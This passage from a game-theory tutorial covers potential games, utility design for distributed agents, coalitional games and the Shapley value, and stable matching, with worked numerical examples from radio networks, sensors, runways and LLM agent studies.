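An ordinal potential only has to move in the same direction as the switching player's payoff. Take the two firms that face a price of 12 minus their total output and choose their outputs at the same time. Firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). Multiplying by the rival's output gives

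Φ = q₁q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂).

Firm 1 cannot change q₂, so as long as q₂ is positive, its profit and Φ rise and fall together. The same is true for firm 2. Φ is highest when each firm produces 4, which is the equilibrium. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, gives this function for any number of firms with the same unit cost. (When demand is a straight line, as here, an exact potential also exists.)

The weakest kind is a generalised ordinal potential. It rises whenever a player gains by switching strategies, but it may also change when the switching player is indifferent. *Potential Games*, a set of lecture slides from CWI, the Dutch institute for mathematics and computer science, gives an example, with the row player's payoff listed first.

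| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 (Φ = 0) | 2, 0 (Φ = 3) |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 (Φ = 1) | 0, 1 (Φ = 2) |

Starting from Top and Left, the row player gains by moving to Bottom, the column player then gains by moving to Right, and the row player then gains by returning to Top. Φ has to rise with each of these three moves, so it must be higher at Top and Right than at Top and Left. But the column player gets 0 from either column when the row player plays Top, so an ordinal potential would need the same value in both top cells. The game therefore has no ordinal potential.

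### Testing for an exact potential

In a four-step cycle, one player switches strategy, a second player switches, the first switches back, and then the second switches back. Everyone ends with their original strategy, so the net change in Φ is zero. If Φ is an exact potential, the switching players' four gains must therefore add up to zero. Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse, that a game has an exact potential if the gains add up to zero around every such cycle.

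The UC Santa Barbara notes apply the test to this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

From Top and Left, the row player moves to Bottom and loses 1, the column player moves to Right and gains 1, the row player returns to Top and gains 3, and the column player returns to Left and gains 1. The sum is 4, so the game has no exact potential, although Top and Left is a pure equilibrium. A weighted potential is also impossible, because each player's gains add up to 2 and no positive weights can make the two totals cancel.

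However, the game has an ordinal potential, which is 0 for Bottom and Left, 1 for Bottom and Right, 2 for Top and Right, and 3 for Top and Left. Failing the cycle test therefore doesn't mean that players' improving moves will lead them back to where they started.

### Why selfish improvement comes to an end

Rosenthal's argument applies to every game with finitely many players and strategies that has any of these four kinds of potential. An outcome with the highest Φ is a pure equilibrium, because a player who gained by switching strategies would raise Φ above its maximum, which is impossible.

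A game has the finite improvement property if, when players switch strategies one at a time and only when the switch raises their own payoff, play never returns to an earlier outcome and must end at a pure equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley showed that a finite game has this property exactly when it has a generalised ordinal potential.

The argument shows only that the number of steps to an equilibrium cannot exceed the number of outcomes, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 players with three strategies each. It does not show which equilibrium the players will reach.

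Each player only needs to know whether switching would raise their own payoff while the others stay put. They don't need to know anyone else's payoffs, or that a potential exists. But they have to take turns. If Ana and Ben both start by pumping lightly and respond to each other at the same moment, both switch to heavy pumping, then both switch back, and they keep alternating without settling.

### Congestion games in disguise

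Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that any finite game with an exact potential can be written as a congestion game by defining resources that reproduce every player's payoffs.

One way to do this is to handle the two parts of a player's payoff separately. For the Φ part, each outcome gets its own resource. A strategy uses the resources of all the outcomes in which it appears, so when Ana pumps heavily she uses the resources for "heavy, light" and "heavy, heavy". All the players use a resource only if its outcome occurs. Each resource gives every player the Φ of its outcome when all the players use it, and nothing otherwise.

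The part of a player's payoff that depends only on the others' strategies needs one resource for each player and each combination of the other players' strategies. That player always uses the resource, and each other player uses it unless they choose their strategy from that combination. The player is then its only user exactly when the combination occurs, so the resource can give the right payoff to a single user and zero to a larger group.

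The well game needs eight such resources, while a game with 20 players and two strategies each needs more than 11 million. A more efficient construction could reduce that number, but some games of this size would still need more than 50,000 resources. The potential of such a game can have about a million independent values, and each resource supplies only 20 numbers, one for each possible count of users.

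The theorem is therefore of little use for computation. The bounds on the price of anarchy in road networks don't apply either, because they assume costs that rise steadily with use, and these invented resources give a nonzero payoff at only one level of use.

### A high potential can mean low welfare

Monderer and Shapley used a prisoner's dilemma to illustrate their definition.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
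|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 6, 6 (Φ = 0) | 0, 9 (Φ = 3) |
| **Player defects** | 9, 0 (Φ = 3) | 1, 1 (Φ = 4) |

The total payoff is 12 if both players cooperate, 9 if one defects and 2 if both do. Φ ranks these outcomes in the opposite order. It measures only how a switch changes the payoff of the player who makes it. When a player defects against a cooperator, the defector gains 3 and the other loses 6, but Φ still rises by 3.

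Radio transmitters can have the same problem. Yamamoto (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks*, covers games in which devices choose their transmission power. Suppose several transmitters send to one receiver, and each wants the highest data rate. A transmitter's rate is

log₂(1 + own signal / (noise + others' signals)),

which equals

log₂(noise + all signals) − log₂(noise + others' signals).

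The transmitter cannot affect the second term, so the first is an exact potential. It rises with every transmitter's power, so in equilibrium they all transmit at full power. With two transmitters, noise of 1 and a maximum signal of 10 each, both reach a rate of 0.93, for a total of 1.87. If one stayed silent, the other alone would reach 3.46.

### Making welfare the potential

An engineer who programs a team of drones or sensors can choose what each of them tries to maximise. This is called utility design. One option is to give each agent its marginal contribution to welfare W:

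agent's payoff = W with the agent − W without it.

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so when the agent switches, its payoff and W change by the same amount. W is therefore an exact potential, and the best assignment is an equilibrium. The tolls for discrete drivers follow the same principle, since each driver pays for the extra cost they impose on the others.

Suppose one sensor can watch a bridge worth 10 or a gate worth 9, and a second can watch the same bridge or a shed worth 1. If both watch the bridge, its value counts only once.

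| Sensor 1 watches | Sensor 2 watches | W | Sensor 1's payoff | Sensor 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Bridge | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | Shed | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Gate | Bridge | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Gate | Shed | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The third row is the best assignment and an equilibrium. The second row is also an equilibrium, because sensor 1 would lose 1 by moving to the gate and sensor 2 would lose 1 by moving to the bridge. If the sensors settle on the second assignment, they cover only 58 per cent of what they could.

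In covering problems, marginal-contribution payoffs guarantee at least half the best possible welfare in every pure equilibrium. Suppose an equilibrium covers sites worth W in total. An agent that switched to its role in the best assignment would earn at least the value of the sites it covers there that the equilibrium misses, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least that high. The missed sites in the best assignment are therefore worth no more than the agents' combined payoffs. Each agent's payoff counts only the sites that it alone covers, so the payoffs add up to at most W. The best assignment is thus worth at most 2W, with at most W from sites the equilibrium also covers and at most W from those it misses.

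### Better guarantees and what they cost

In welfare-maximisation problems, researchers define the price of anarchy as the worst equilibrium's welfare divided by the best possible welfare, so it is at most 1 and higher is better. It is ½ for covering problems in which each agent's payoff is its marginal contribution to welfare.

Another rule divides a site's value equally among the agents that cover it. In the example above, this produces the best allocation. Sensor 2 would earn 5 by joining sensor 1 at the bridge, so it leaves the shed, and sensor 1 then moves to the gate. But if both sensors can watch either the bridge or a gate worth only 4, each earns 5 from sharing the bridge and stays there, although splitting up would raise the total from 10 to 14. With marginal contributions, one of them would move to the gate. For large groups, equal shares guarantee no more than ½ either.

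Martin Gairing derived the best rule for covering problems in 2009. In a large group, it gives each of two agents at the same site about 42 per cent of the site's value, and each of three about 25 per cent. These amounts lie between those given by the other two rules. The guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP, even if it runs centrally with full information.

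Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) identified a drawback of this rule in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*. With the gate worth 4, each sensor still earns about 4.2 at the shared bridge, so the best assignment is not an equilibrium. They prove that a trade-off between the worst and best equilibria is unavoidable when agents know only their own options and how many others have chosen each one. Any rule that guarantees 1 − 1/e of the optimum in the worst equilibrium can also leave the best equilibrium at only 1 − 1/e. Any rule that always keeps the optimum as an equilibrium guarantees at most ½ in the worst one. If agents also know roughly how valuable the best uncovered site is, a suitable rule can guarantee 1 − 1/e in the worst equilibrium and keep the optimum as an equilibrium.

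In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) compared the rules on a problem in which 10 vehicles attack 11 targets and each attack succeeds with probability 0.8. They generated 100,000 random instances, gave each vehicle two possible targets, and checked every combination of targets to find the worst equilibrium and the best assignment.

| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best welfare | Lowest share in 100,000 instances |
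|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Best design | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The best design also did better across most of the range of results, even though it optimises only the worst case. Random instances are easier than the worst ones, so the figures in the last column are not guarantees.

They also simulated 100 wireless stations that each stored 5 of 1,000 popular files, comparing equal shares with the best design. The stations took turns choosing best responses and settled after five or six rounds on average, and the slowest of 100,000 runs took 11 rounds. Exponentially long sequences of best responses are possible in theory, but none occurred in these runs.

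### Agents that cannot see one another

All these guarantees assume that an agent knows how many others have chosen each of its options, which may not hold if, for example, drones over a disaster area lose contact with one another. Singh and Brown (2026) prove in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* that if even one agent in a covering problem cannot see the choice of one other, no payment rule can guarantee more than ½. The marginal-contribution rule still guarantees ½ as long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other's choice.

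The guarantee falls further when several agents can't see any others. If three out of ten agents are blind in this way but the other seven can see them, the guarantee is ¼. The three blind agents may all choose the same attractive site, when each could have covered a different site worth almost as much and left the attractive one to a fourth agent.

Communication is less valuable when agents reinforce one another, so that each additional agent at a site adds more value than the one before. Singh and Brown show that agents can then ignore one another without lowering the best possible guarantee. But that guarantee may be poor. If the value of a site grows with the square of the number of agents there, the guarantee for a team of ten is only 10 per cent.

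Their results cover only pure equilibria, and a game has none under some patterns of communication. *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games* (Collins, Hill and Brown, 2026) gives an example in which three agents keep switching because information flows between them in a loop.

Collins and colleagues also ask which communication links a team needs. They assume that each agent covers one site, that the agents can choose sites without overlapping, and that no agent values two of its options equally. Their algorithm finds an equilibrium without overlaps, then keeps a link from one agent to another only if the second would otherwise want the first one's site. This equilibrium becomes the only one, so the worst outcome is at least as good as with full communication. Removing any one of the remaining links would mean that the chosen equilibrium is no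 longer an equilibrium.

Extra links can lower the guarantee. In one of their examples, four agents cover sites worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for a total of 3. An additional link lets the second and third agents see each other, so they can also settle with the second at the 0.7 site and the third at the 0.8 site. The fourth agent sees the third but not the second, so it treats the 0.7 site as free, joins the second agent there and leaves the 0.6 site uncovered. The guarantee drops from 1 to 0.8.

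This is consistent with the limit of ½, which applies when the designer must choose a payment rule before knowing the sites and the agents' options. Collins and colleagues fit the network to a game they already know, and their algorithm handles 1,000 agents in milliseconds. However, a designer who knows the game that well could also tell each agent directly where to go.

### Noisy learning

Agents that accept only improvements can get stuck at a poor equilibrium. Log-linear learning lets them escape by making occasional mistakes. At each step, one randomly chosen agent revises its action by logit choice, so it usually picks the best action but sometimes a worse one. In a game with an exact potential, the long-run share of time spent at outcome a is

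exp(βΦ(a)) / Σ exp(βΦ(b)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes b. If a single switch connects two outcomes, logit choice makes the switch towards the higher Φ more likely than the reverse by a factor of exp(β × the difference in Φ). Movements in the two directions balance when the shares of time differ by the same factor. As β grows, the agents spend nearly all their time where Φ is highest. With marginal-contribution payoffs, that is the assignment with the highest welfare.

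Suppose the bridge, gate and shed are worth 10, 6 and 4. The best assignment covers a total value of 16, and the worse equilibrium covers 14. To leave that equilibrium, a sensor has to make a switch that lowers its own payoff by 4.

| β | Share of time at the best assignment | Average revisions before leaving the worse equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 per cent | 8 |
| 1 | 88 per cent | 56 |
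| 2 | 98 per cent | About 3,000 |
| 3 | 99.8 per cent | About 163,000 |

Even after leaving, the sensors fall straight back about half the time. More reliable agents therefore take much longer to correct a bad start.

*Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) bounds how long the process takes to get within ε of the highest potential. An earlier bound applied only to interchangeable players and grew exponentially with 1/ε and with the number of actions. The new bound covers all potential games, grows only polynomially with 1/ε, and allows for noisy payoffs and limited feedback. In *Revisiting log-linear learning*, Marden and Shamma (2012) examine how far a designer can relax other requirements, such as strict turn-taking, and still have the agents favour the highest potential.

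When β cannot be raised, adding connections between agents can sometimes compensate. Wang and colleagues study agents who gain by attempting a task together with their neighbours in a network. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the β needed for reliable coordination is inversely proportional to that number, because the payoffs from each neighbour add up and an agent loses more by making a mistake.

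### Radio channels and public services

Channel assignment is one of the most common applications. Yamamoto describes three transmitter-receiver pairs that share two channels, where each pair aims to minimize the interference it receives. Suppose pair 1 receives 2 units of interference from pair 3 and 1 from pair 2, pair 2 receives 2 from pair 1 and 1 from pair 3, and pair 3 receives 2 from pair 2 and 1 from pair 1.

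If pairs 1 and 2 share a channel, pair 2 moves to join pair 3. Pair 3 now suffers more interference and moves to join pair 1. Pair 1 then moves to join pair 2. After six moves, every pair is back on its original channel. The game has no pure equilibrium and therefore no potential of any kind.

This problem arises because the interference is asymmetric. If any two pairs disturbed each other equally, a pair's move would change the interference it causes by as much as the interference it receives. The negative of half the total interference would then be an exact potential. Yamamoto's survey includes several models with this symmetry, such as those in which the players are access points that interfere with one another directly.

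Even without symmetric interference, the game has a potential again if each pair's cost is its marginal contribution to total interference, which is the interference it causes plus the interference it receives. Any two pairs that share a channel then have a cost of 3 each, so neither gains by moving and the cycle stops. In practice, a pair's own receiver cannot measure the interference the pair causes, so the other pairs have to report it.

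Lei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Spatio-Temporal Reinforcement Learning Framework for Collaborative Public Resource Allocation*, apply potential games to mobile public services, such as ambulances and testing units, that follow crowds around a city. Each unit's payoff is the number of people it serves, and they propose the total number served as the potential. They train a reinforcement-learning system with this total as its reward, and it outperforms existing methods by up to 40 per cent on two real-world datasets.

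The proof that the total is a potential assumes that one unit's move never changes how many people another serves. That assumption fails when units can serve the same people. Suppose 100 people are waiting and two units can serve up to 80 each, so the first serves 80 and the second 20. If the first leaves for an empty area, its payoff falls by 80, but the total falls by only 20 because the second unit now serves 80. Setting each unit's payoff to its marginal contribution to the total would fix the proof. The measured gains don't depend on the proof, because a central controller directs all the units to maximise the total, rather than each unit maximising its own payoff.

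## Coalitional games: dividing what a group gains together

A coalitional game assumes that agreements are binding, so Ana and Ben can both promise to pump lightly and only have to decide how to divide the 12 they earn.

The modeller starts with a characteristic function v, which gives the total payoff v(S) that each coalition (group of players) S can secure by working together. The coalition of all players, N, is called the grand coalition. In the well game, either farmer can guarantee 3 alone by pumping lightly, so v(Ana) = v(Ben) = 3. Together they can secure 12, so v(Ana, Ben) = 12.

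This description leaves out a great deal. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, places it last in a series of simplifications. A game tree shows who moves when, and what each player knows at that point. A payoff table drops the timing but keeps the strategies, and a characteristic function drops the strategies too. For example, v does not show that Ana gets her 3 by pumping lightly. The basic model also leaves out private information by assuming that everyone knows what each group is worth.

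The basic model also assumes that payoff is transferable, meaning that players can move it among themselves one for one, as they can with money. Players cannot transfer some payoffs this way, such as a phone's data rate. The modeller must then list the combinations of individual payoffs that each group can reach, instead of a single total.

### Divisions that no group would leave

A division of v(N) is in the core if every group receives at least as much in total as it could secure by itself. If xᵢ is player i's share, the shares must add up to v(N), and for every group S

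Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S),

where the sum runs over the members of S. For Ana and Ben, the core contains every division of the 12 that gives each of them at least 3. Francis Edgeworth described the idea in 1881, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in the 1950s.

The core can also be empty. Suppose a water authority will pay a grant of $1 million for a joint project by any two of three farmers, or by all three. In millions of dollars, v(S) is then 1 for any group of two or three and 0 for a farmer alone. If two farmers take ½ each, the third can offer one of them 0.6 to switch partners, keeping the other 0.4. The farmer left out can then make a similar offer. No division ends this process, because at least one farmer always has a positive share, and the other two could split that share between them by doing a project without that farmer.

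For a division to be in the core, each of the three pairs must receive at least 1. Adding the three pairs' totals counts every farmer's share twice, so the shares must add up to at least half of 3, or 1.5, but the grant is only 1. A grant of 1.5 for a project by all three would be enough, because giving each farmer ½ would satisfy every pair.

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently turned this calculation into a general test. Imagine that each farmer spends half the time in each of two pairs. Every pair then operates half the time and earns ½, so the three pairs earn 1.5 between them. More generally, give each group S a weight w(S) between 0 and 1, so that the weights of the groups containing any given player add up to 1. A game is balanced if, for every such set of weights,

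Σ w(S) × v(S) ≤ v(N).

The core is non-empty exactly when the game is balanced (the Bondareva–Shapley theorem). A game is balanced if the grand coalition earns at least as much as its members could by sharing their time among smaller groups. The proof uses linear programming duality to show that the smallest total payment that would satisfy every group equals the most the members could earn by sharing their time this way.

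When the core is empty, a contract can sometimes still hold a group together by penalizing members who leave. If each farmer gets ⅓ of the grant, a pair that leaves gains ⅓ between them, and no other division reduces the largest gain available to a pair. A penalty of ⅓ on any pair that leaves would therefore be just enough to keep the three together.

### Paying players for what they add

When the core contains many divisions, or none, the players may still want a rule that picks exactly one. If each player is paid what the group would lose without them, the payments may not sum to what the group earns. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse where the largest packages need three robots. When three companies supply one robot each, the job fails if any one of them withdraws, so each could claim the whole fee. *The Shapley Value* (Jackson,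 Leyton-Brown and Shoham) uses the same kind of example to show why players' contributions need weights.

The Shapley value supplies those weights by imagining that the players join one at a time, in random order. Each player's share is the average amount they add to the players already there:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of players, |S| is the number of players in S, and the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain player i. The weight is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. In the warehouse, each robot arrives last in a third of the orders, so each company gets a third of the fee.

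Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(N).
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Dummy player:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if two games are combined by adding their worths, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

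Serrano considers additivity the hardest condition to defend as a principle of fairness, since it mainly simplifies the mathematics. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that one can replace both additivity and the dummy-player condition with the requirement that a player's share depend only on what that player adds to each group. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets this requirement along with efficiency and symmetry.

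The Shapley value can differ greatly from a division by size. In one of Serrano's examples, a parliament has two parties with 46 seats each, one with 5 and three with 1 each, and 51 votes win. Any two of the three largest parties have a majority, and the single-seat parties never affect the outcome, so the Shapley value gives the party with 5 seats a third of the power. The core is empty because the three largest parties are in the same position as the farmers competing for a grant.

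### Three airlines and one runway

Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen applied the Shapley value to airport charges in 1973. Suppose three airlines, A, B and C, need runways that would cost 3, 6 and 12 million dollars. A runway long enough for C's aircraft also serves the others, so a group pays only for the longest runway any member needs. The table shows how much each airline adds to the cost in every joining order.

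| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| **Average** | **1** | **2.5** | **8.5** |

A quicker calculation divides the runway into sections. All three airlines need the first section, which costs 3, so each pays 1. Only B and C need the next section, which costs another 3, so they pay 1.5 each. C alone pays the remaining 6. This works because additivity lets us treat each section as a separate game, in which symmetry and efficiency divide the cost equally among the airlines that need the section. The others are dummy players and pay nothing. The same method can divide the upkeep of an irrigation ditch, where the farms whose water flows through a stretch share the cost of that stretch.

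Since this is a game of costs, a division is in the core if no group pays more than it would pay to build its own runway.

| Group | Pays together | Cost of its own runway |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2.5 | 6 |
| C | 8.5 | 12 |
| A and B | 3.5 | 6 |
| A and C | 9.5 | 12 |
| B and C | 11 | 12 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 12 |

The Shapley value passes every test. An equal split would fail, because A would pay 4 for a runway it could build for 3. But other divisions also pass, including one in which C pays the full 12 and the others pay nothing.

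We can see why the Shapley value had to pass by restating the problem in terms of gains. Let v(S) be what a group S saves by building one runway instead of one for each member. A and B save 3, A and C save 3, B and C save 6, and all three save 9. B therefore adds 3 by joining A, 6 by joining C, and 6 by joining A and C together. A game of gains is convex if, as here, no player adds less to a larger group than to a smaller group within it.

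Suppose the players in a convex game join in some order and each receives what they add. For any group S, each member arrives to find the earlier members of S already there, perhaps with some outsiders. Convexity means that the outsiders cannot reduce what the new arrival adds, so the members of S receive at least v(S) between them. This holds for every group, so the payments are in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these payments over all joining orders. An average of core divisions also gives every group at least its worth, so the Shapley value is in the core too. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, proved that it is the centre of gravity of the core's extreme points.

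### When the Shapley value falls outside the core

The game among members of an energy community, who trade locally generated power, may not be convex. Suppose a house with solar panels sells its monthly surplus to the grid for $8, while each of two neighbours would pay the grid $20 for the same amount of power. The owner and one neighbour together save $12 a month by trading directly. The surplus is only enough for one neighbour, so all three together still save only $12.

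A neighbour adds $12 when joining the owner alone, but nothing once the other neighbour has joined. The Shapley value therefore gives the owner $8 and each neighbour $2. This division is outside the core because the owner and one neighbour receive $10 between them but could save $12 without the other. The only core division gives the owner the full $12, because the two neighbours compete for the surplus until its price reaches $20. This example is a small market whose core is a set of matchings with prices. If the surplus doubled, the three would save $24 together, and the Shapley value of $12 for the owner and $6 for each neighbour would be in the core.

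Scarcity determines core payments in a broader class of problems, where players pool resources, combine them in fixed proportions to make products, and sell the products at given prices. The shadow price of a resource is the amount by which one more unit would raise the pool's profit. Paying all members for their resources at shadow prices always gives a division in the core. At these prices, the resources needed to make a product are worth at least as much as the product, so no group could earn more by leaving and using its own resources.

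Whether the core or the Shapley value is more suitable can depend on who must agree to the division. Serrano describes a bargaining procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, who also derived the Shapley value from a potential function. In the simplest version of the procedure, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, which takes effect only if everyone else accepts it. If anyone refuses, the proposer drops out with nothing and the rest continue.

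In the energy community, the owner can propose to keep all $12, because the neighbours would have nothing to trade if the owner dropped out. But a neighbour who makes the proposal must offer $6 each to the owner and the other neighbour, since they would expect that much from bargaining without the proposer. The owner receives $12 a third of the time and $6 otherwise. The average payoffs are therefore $8 for the owner and $2 for each neighbour, which equal their Shapley values.

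Motty Perry and Philip Reny studied a different procedure in which anyone can make an offer to any group at any time, and a group that accepts can leave with what it is worth. If the game and every smaller game within it have non-empty cores, its stable results under this procedure are the core divisions. The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable prediction for an energy community where every household must sign the agreement, but the core is a better guide if two households can make a private deal.

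### Computing the value

A group of n players has 2ⁿ possible coalitions, including the empty one. With 30 players there are more than a billion, so the full formula is impractical unless the problem has a special structure like the runway's. An analyst can instead draw joining orders at random and average what each player adds. For 30 players, 10,000 random orders require valuing at most 300,000 coalitions.

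The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. Airline C's added cost has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so an estimate from 100 random orders is typically off from the true value of 8.5 by about 0.27. With 10,000 orders, the error falls to about 0.03. Random sampling is less useful for checking whether a division is in the core, because the sample can easily miss the one group that would gain by leaving.

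If there are only a few players, measuring the worth of every group may be feasible. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for AI coding agents. The players were three resources: computation (an extra planning step), information (a written specification) and feedback (a report from running public tests). After an agent had written a faulty program, they gave a model one chance to repair it with each of the eight combinations of resources. The worth of a combination was the share of hidden tests that the repaired program passed.

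They mainly used the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every group a player could join. With three players, each player has four such groups, each weighted ¼. The Shapley value instead gives ⅓ to the empty group, ⅙ to each of the other two players alone, and ⅓ to the pair. Banzhaf values need not add up to the total gain, but both methods ranked the resources identically for every model.

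| Resource | Average increase in the share of hidden tests passed, across six models |
|---|---|
| Information | 0.064 to 0.136 |
| Computation | 0.007 to 0.131 |
| Feedback | 0.007 to 0.033 |

These figures come from 194 faulty functions. Computation helped the weakest model most and barely helped the strongest. Resources tended to substitute for one another, so adding a second one helped less than it would have alone, the opposite of what happens in a convex game. On 126 harder failures in full software projects, a specification was worth between 0.048 and 0.103, while code retrieved from the project was worth almost nothing. But the specifications for these projects were based on the known fix, so the result shows what the right information would be worth, not whether an agent could obtain it.

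The values can guide spending. Choosing resources by their gain per unit of cost achieved 80 to 99 per cent of the best gain possible within the budget on the functions. When the models chose one resource themselves, three of the four chose feedback at least 95 per cent of the time, and on the functions they did worse than random choice. The experiment values resources for a single agent and does not divide a budget among several agents. The core does not apply here, because computation and feedback are not agents that could leave to form their own group.

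### When the players form several groups

The runway and energy community examples both assume that everyone stays together. This makes sense if the game is superadditive, meaning that two separate groups never lose by merging, since they can carry on as before. In *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks*, Saad, Han and colleagues (2009) distinguish such games from coalition formation games, in which cooperation also has drawbacks and the modeller must work out which groups will form. Their third class contains games in which a group's worth depends on the links between its members.

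Coalitional games are often used to model radio transmitters. *A Distributed Merge and Split Algorithm for Fair Cooperation in Wireless Networks* (2008) shows that when cooperating uses up some of the transmitters' resources, the game is generally not superadditive and its core is generally empty. The transmitters therefore form smaller groups by repeatedly merging and splitting.

*Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) describes a common version of the rules. Groups merge if at least one member gains and none loses, and a group splits under the same condition. If a group's payoffs depend only on its own members, each step raises the players' total payoff. There are finitely many ways to group the players, so the process stops whatever the starting point.

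Suppose four identical devices each get a data rate of 1 alone, 1.5 in a pair, 1.6 in a group of three, and 1.2 in a group of four, where coordination takes up much of their time. If they start alone and form two pairs, merging stops there, because combining the pairs would lower everyone's rate. If three merge first, merging also stops, because admitting the fourth would lower the other three's rates. The two pairs have a total rate of 6, while the group of three and the lone device have 5.8, so the order of the merges affects the total rate.

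This is also a hedonic game, in which players care only about who is in their own group. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) defines three standard kinds of stability for such games. A grouping is Nash-stable if no player would rather join another group or be alone. It is individually stable if no player can gain from such a move without hurting someone in the group they join. It is core-stable if no set of players could form a new group in which all of them do better.

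| Grouping | Rate per device | Merge-and-split stops here | Nash-stable | Individually stable | Core-stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1.2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two pairs | 1.5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Three and one | 1.6 for three, 1 for the other | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The group of four is Nash-stable because a device that left would drop to 1 on its own, even though all four would do better in pairs. The two pairs are not Nash-stable because any device would rather join the other pair to make a group of three. Merge-and-split rules do not allow this move because it would hurt the partner left behind. Engineers who report a stable grouping therefore need to say which moves the devices could make.

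In *Applications of Game Theory in Vehicular Networks*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) found little research that used cooperative games to share radio spectrum among vehicles. They attributed this to the difficulty of building stable coalitions among selfish competitors that keep moving.

Guo and colleagues tested whether language models form stable groups. Before answering a question, six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, repeatedly chose whether to stay in their group or move. Each condition had 400 trials. With direct prompts, 41.8 per cent of the trials ended in a grouping the researchers classed as Nash-stable. The figure was 58.4 per cent when the agents reasoned step by step, and 73.2 per cent when the prompt told them to compare the groups' skills, likely performance and coordination costs.

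However, these percentages do not show that the agents found groups that served their interests. The researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the results are better evidence of how consistently the agents stated their preferences. That consistency rose from 64 per cent with direct prompts to 86 per cent with the detailed one. The paper's payoff formula subtracts a coordination cost from a group's combined skill and divides the result equally. By that formula, every agent earns at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.20 in any group, so the only Nash-stable outcome is for all six to work alone. Yet in one trial that the paper presents as a success, an agent left a solo position worth 0.57 to join a group that gave each member about 0.04.

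### When outsiders affect what a group is worth

An airline's own runway costs the same whatever the other airlines build, but with many shared resources, what a group earns depends on what outsiders do. Suppose three fleets fish the same waters, and each unit of effort earns 12 minus the total effort. If all three cooperate, they limit their total effort to 6 and earn 36, or 12 each. If one leaves and the other two stay together, each side chooses an effort of 4 and earns 16. If all three fish separately, each chooses 3 and earns 9.

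A single fleet is therefore worth 16 if the others stay together and 9 if they separate, so no single number v(S) describes its worth. For such cases, Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed games in partition form, where a group's worth depends on how the other players are organised. Saad and colleagues describe these games as inherently complex to solve.

The core now depends on what a departing fleet expects the others to do. If it expects them to stay together, it will demand at least 16. Three such demands add up to 48, which is more than the 36 available, so the core is empty. If it expects them to separate, it will accept 12. Unless a contract binds the remaining two fleets to each other, the second expectation is more plausible, because they would earn 8 each together and 9 each apart. A very cautious fleet might assume that the others would overfish until nobody earned anything.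 It would then accept any share, even zero, and the core would contain every division in which no fleet's share is negative.

The Shapley value has a similar problem. *A Value for Games with n Players and r Alternatives* reports that infinitely many rules satisfy the usual four properties once a group's worth depends on how outsiders are organised. A modeller must add further conditions to get a unique division, and the choice of conditions can change the fleets' shares.

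## Matching games: pairing two sides by preference

A matching game forms pairs with one agent from each side, such as a computing task and a server. In the basic model, each agent ranks the partners it would accept and prefers any of them to having none, and there is no total payoff to divide. A task's ranking might reflect how quickly each server could finish it, and a server's might reflect what its owner would earn from each task.

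A matching gives each agent at most one partner. Two agents form a blocking pair if each prefers the other to what it has now. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pairs and no agent has an unacceptable partner. In this model, the set of stable matchings is the core, because a larger group can achieve only what its pairs can achieve on their own.

### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, proved that a stable matching always exists by giving a procedure that finds one. Agents on one side propose to their favourites. Each agent on the other side provisionally holds the best proposal so far and rejects the rest. Rejected agents propose to their next choices until nobody has a further proposal to make, and the held proposals then become final.

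Suppose three tasks need servers, and each server can take one task.

| Task | Ranking | Server | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | X, Y, Z | X | b, a, c |
| b | X, Z, Y | Y | a, c, b |
| c | Y, X, Z | Z | a, b, c |

If the tasks propose, the procedure takes four rounds.

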